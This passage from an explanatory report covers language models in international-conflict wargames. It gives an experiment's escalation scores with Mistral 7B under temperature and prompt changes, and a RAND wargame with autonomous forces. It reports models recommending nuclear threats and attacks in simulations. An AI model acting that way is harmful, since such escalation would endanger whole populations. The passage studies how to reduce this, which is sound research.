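This variation between runs makes it harder to tell decisions from accidents. If a model recommends a nuclear threat in one run out of five and restraint in the other four, the threat isn't an execution error, because the model did recommend it. But calling it a settled policy would be misleading. An opponent that treats the threat as proof of hostile aims may be inferring too much from one random draw.

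### Making models less random

Elbaum and Panter tested whether simple changes could make models less warlike. They repeated part of Rivera and colleagues' game with a small model, Mistral 7B, and ran each version ten times. They measured escalation by giving −2 points to actions such as starting peace talks and 60 to a nuclear attack.

| Version | Average escalation score | Change |
|---|---|---|
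| Standard prompt, temperature 1 | 6.37 | |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | −38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | −48% |
| Asked to plan how to balance aims and risks | 4.61 | −28% |
| Asked to think about de-escalation | 2.76 | −57% |

Lowering a model's temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it chooses words, makes it more predictable, but makes it safer only if its most likely action is safe. Reducing the temperature from 1 to 0.5 squares the odds between any two choices of the next word. If a single word decided between a mild action and a violent one, and the odds were 9 to 1 in favour of the mild one, they would become 81 to 1, and the chance of violence would fall from 10 per cent to about 1.2 per cent. But if the violent action had been the more likely one by the same odds, the change would make violence almost certain.

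The experiment nearly isolates the effect of unpredictability, but it made all eight nations less random at once. Each nation may have escalated less because its own choices were milder, or because its neighbours were more predictable. To separate these causes, researchers could lower the temperature for one nation and watch how the other seven responded. They would also have to keep that nation's average aggression the same, since its neighbours might otherwise be responding to a more peaceful country rather than a more predictable one.

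Asking the model to think about de-escalation worked best, and prevented nuclear attacks in all ten runs. Adding a short summary of research on escalation reduced the average score by only 8 per cent. The game could not measure whether nations achieved their other aims, so it can't show how the extra restraint affected those aims. Elbaum and Panter chose a model with little safety training because they thought it would be a hard test, but they note that the results may not apply to other models.

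### People in command of automated forces

None of these simulations included people responding to machines. For its 2020 report *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, RAND, an American research institute, ran a wargame in which human players had AI and autonomous systems among their forces. The speed of those systems led to inadvertent escalation, in which someone acts deliberately but the action proves more escalatory than they expected. This differs from the accidents in Payne's game, where the action itself was unintended. RAND also expects machines to be worse than people at understanding signals, especially signals of de-escalation. The wargame was exploratory, so these findings are better treated as warnings to investigate than as measured effects.

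Players also tried to show resolve by changing how much their systems could do on their own. Giving a machine more control may make a threat more credible, as with the automated nuclear threats that British MPs considered. But if more control also makes malfunctions more likely, the other side has better reason to believe an attack was an accident, and an aggressor has a better excuse. In the missile example, raising the weekly chance of an accident from 1 to 5 per cent lowers the probability A should assign to a deliberate attack from 17 to 10 per cent, even if B did mean to attack.
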